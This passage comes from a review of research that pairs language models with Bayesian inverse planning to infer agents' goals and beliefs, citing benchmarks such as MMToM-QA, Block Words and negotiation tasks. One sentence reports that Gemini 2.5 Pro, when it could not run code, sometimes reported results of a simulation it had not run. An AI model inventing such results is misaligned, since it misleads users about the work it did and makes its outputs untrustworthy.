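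The goal questions in MMToM-QA, the household benchmark, allow a comparison with people, though only on accuracy and not on graded ratings. LAIP with GPT-4 got 67.5% right, compared with 74.0% for people and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. LAIP and people had similar overall scores but did well on different types of question. LAIP scored 80.4% and people 65.0% when the observed person had just updated a belief, but LAIP scored 46.6% and people 76.7% when the observed person had a false belief. Because LAIP combines the evidence with exact arithmetic, its errors on the false-belief questions probably came from wrong action probabilities.

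### Where the candidate goals come from

In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) used language models inside an inverse-planning model, both to propose goals for a given setting and to supply the prior over those goals. The language models were more informative in these roles than a baseline prior based only on the structure of the goals. The work was published as a one-page abstract and gives no figures for agreement with people.

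The Block Words experiment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fills part of that gap. There, a simple statistical model of letter sequences proposed the words, and inverse planning weighed them. The researchers varied the way of proposing words and kept the rest fixed, which is a substitution test for the list of candidates:

| How the method proposes words | Overlap with people, proposals alone | Overlap with people, after inverse planning |
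|---|---|---|
| Completes any tower of blocks | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Completes the tower the agent just built, or one that uses a block the agent is digging for | 0.30 | 0.35 |

These figures are for two samples at a time. Poor proposals lowered agreement either way, but inverse planning made up for some of the loss. With 50 samples, inverse planning made up for most of the loss, and agreement reached 0.32 and 0.34 for the two ways of proposing words.

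With exact inference over every possible word, a prior based on ordinary word frequencies fitted people's judgements considerably worse than a flatter version of it. People playing a word game evidently expect rare words more often than they occur in everyday text. A language model trained on everyday text could likewise give rare words too little probability, and more accurate calculation would not correct this.

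The Block Words method may propose "pink" often simply because it is a natural way to complete "ink", which is not evidence that the agent is spelling "pink". To correct for this, the method divides each new word's weight by the probability of proposing it.

### Tracing hypotheses in words

Thought-tracing, a method from Kim and colleagues, does something similar in plain language. The language model writes four hypotheses about what a character is thinking and revises them after each event in the story. It then rates how likely the character's latest action is under each hypothesis, using six options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program turns these ratings into weights. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program duplicates them and drops those with low weights.

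Thought-tracing leaves out the full correction for how often the model proposes a hypothesis, because most providers don't supply the necessary token probabilities. If three of the four hypotheses name the same object, that object has 75% of the weight before the character acts.

The method improved overall accuracy on the household questions for three of the four models tested and lowered it slightly for Llama. On the goal questions, accuracy fell for all four models, for example from 39.8% to 37.8% for GPT-4o and from 42.9% to 27.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Kim and colleagues found that many errors occurred because the models assumed a character was looking for an object that the character kept seeing and left alone. Under inverse planning, walking away from an object is evidence that the character is not looking for it.

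Removing the weighting step lowered overall accuracy on these questions by a further 2 to 9 points, so the weighting helped. But if every hypothesis is about an object the character has just ignored, reweighting them can't produce the right goal.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a robot. A person and the robot built a block structure together, each with a private picture of how it should look from their own side. The robot's language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what the person would do if they had each of four possible pictures and compared the predictions with what the person did. On average, the probability of the true picture rose at both updates. With this inference, teams needed 5.2 steps rather than 6.4, and people's trust in the robot averaged 84.9 rather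 than 81.1. The study had only five participants, so these differences could easily be chance.

### When a model receives the right answer

A model can also have a good posterior and fail to use it. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having language models haggle over a price with a simulated partner. The researchers knew the partner's limit price, urgency and bargaining stance but hid them from the models, so they could compute the exact posterior. They ran each negotiation three ways, with the model inferring these facts itself, receiving the exact posterior every round, or receiving the facts.

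Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact posterior closed 1% of the gap between it and a near-optimal negotiator. The posterior closed 18% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and made GPT-4o mini slightly worse. The models probably made little use of it. It is less likely that their own inference was already good, because the leading models' stated beliefs about the partner did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Even the true facts helped GPT-4o mini little, so its main problem was acting on what it knew.

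Negotiation gains are only an indirect measure of inference, since a better belief may not change the best price to offer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the link between beliefs and answers more directly in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In their task, a user chooses among flights over several rounds, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about features such as price and number of stops, then recommend the next flight.

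The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One, trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian observer, agreed with that observer 84% of the time. The other, trained on the users' true choices, agreed 69% of the time. The researchers then estimated each model's beliefs from its internal activity and fed them into an exact decision rule. The first model's recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed, but the second model's beliefs held more information than it used in its recommendations. Inserting the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second model's recommendations, but not to the first model's level. The second model therefore had worse beliefs and made worse use of them.

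### Can reasoning models do it unaided?

Most of the models in the LAIP study answered without long reasoning, and arithmetic is among the abilities that have improved most since then. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models in an invented world of eight protein classes. The model received the prior, the exact probabilities of every experimental result and the results so far, and had to give the posterior. Without reasoning, recent models often picked the right protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their posteriors were nearly exact, and the remaining errors were numerical slips.

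In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that a simulation was needed, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from a simulation it hadn't run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact posterior. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the strict programs researchers have built around language models to update beliefs may no longer be necessary. In their tests, reasoning models that did the whole update themselves performed about as well as one such system.

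This is good evidence about how models combine observations but not about how they judge actions, because the protein task supplies every likelihood. Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, in which the likelihoods come from the model itself. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. But a model can be perfectly consistent with its likelihoods even if they are wrong about how people act. In the reusable-keys maze, o3 counted the long route ahead as evidence against gem A, an error that better arithmetic would not have fixed.

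Long sequences may also remain difficult. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the belief updates that models stated with updates read from their internal activity. In early rounds of a game, the internal updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones, but the models' updating got worse as the game went on.

### What hybrids cost

LAIP rates each hypothesis in a separate call to the language model. In the first restaurant experiment, 20 hypotheses and four moves take 80 calls for the action probabilities alone, while asking directly after each move takes four. The computation for exact inverse planning also grows with the number of goals times the planning effort for each, so 807 possible words at 100 search steps each need up to 80,700 search steps for a single observed move.

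Answers from separate calls can also contradict each other. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating being above different thresholds. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers usually broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, this fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Asking about every goal together might therefore make a hybrid cheaper and more consistent. In the LAIP study, however, doing all the steps in one answer lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.97 to 0.80.

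*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) also points out that inverse planning needs a hand-written account of how the world works, what agents value and how they choose, and that it can do badly when real behaviour breaks those assumptions. The restaurant prompts likewise had to list which rooms connect and which restaurants are visible from each room. *Who Knows What* describes newer systems that choose the relevant mental states automatically, or that train a model to make the whole inference in one pass. These save manual work, but a model that works in one pass has no separate steps for researchers to replace, so its errors are harder to locate.

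Many hybrids are also limited to a fixed list of goals, such as the robot's four pictures. A language model can extend the list, but Gelpí and colleagues warn that it may add stereotyped goals, which the program would then treat like any other.
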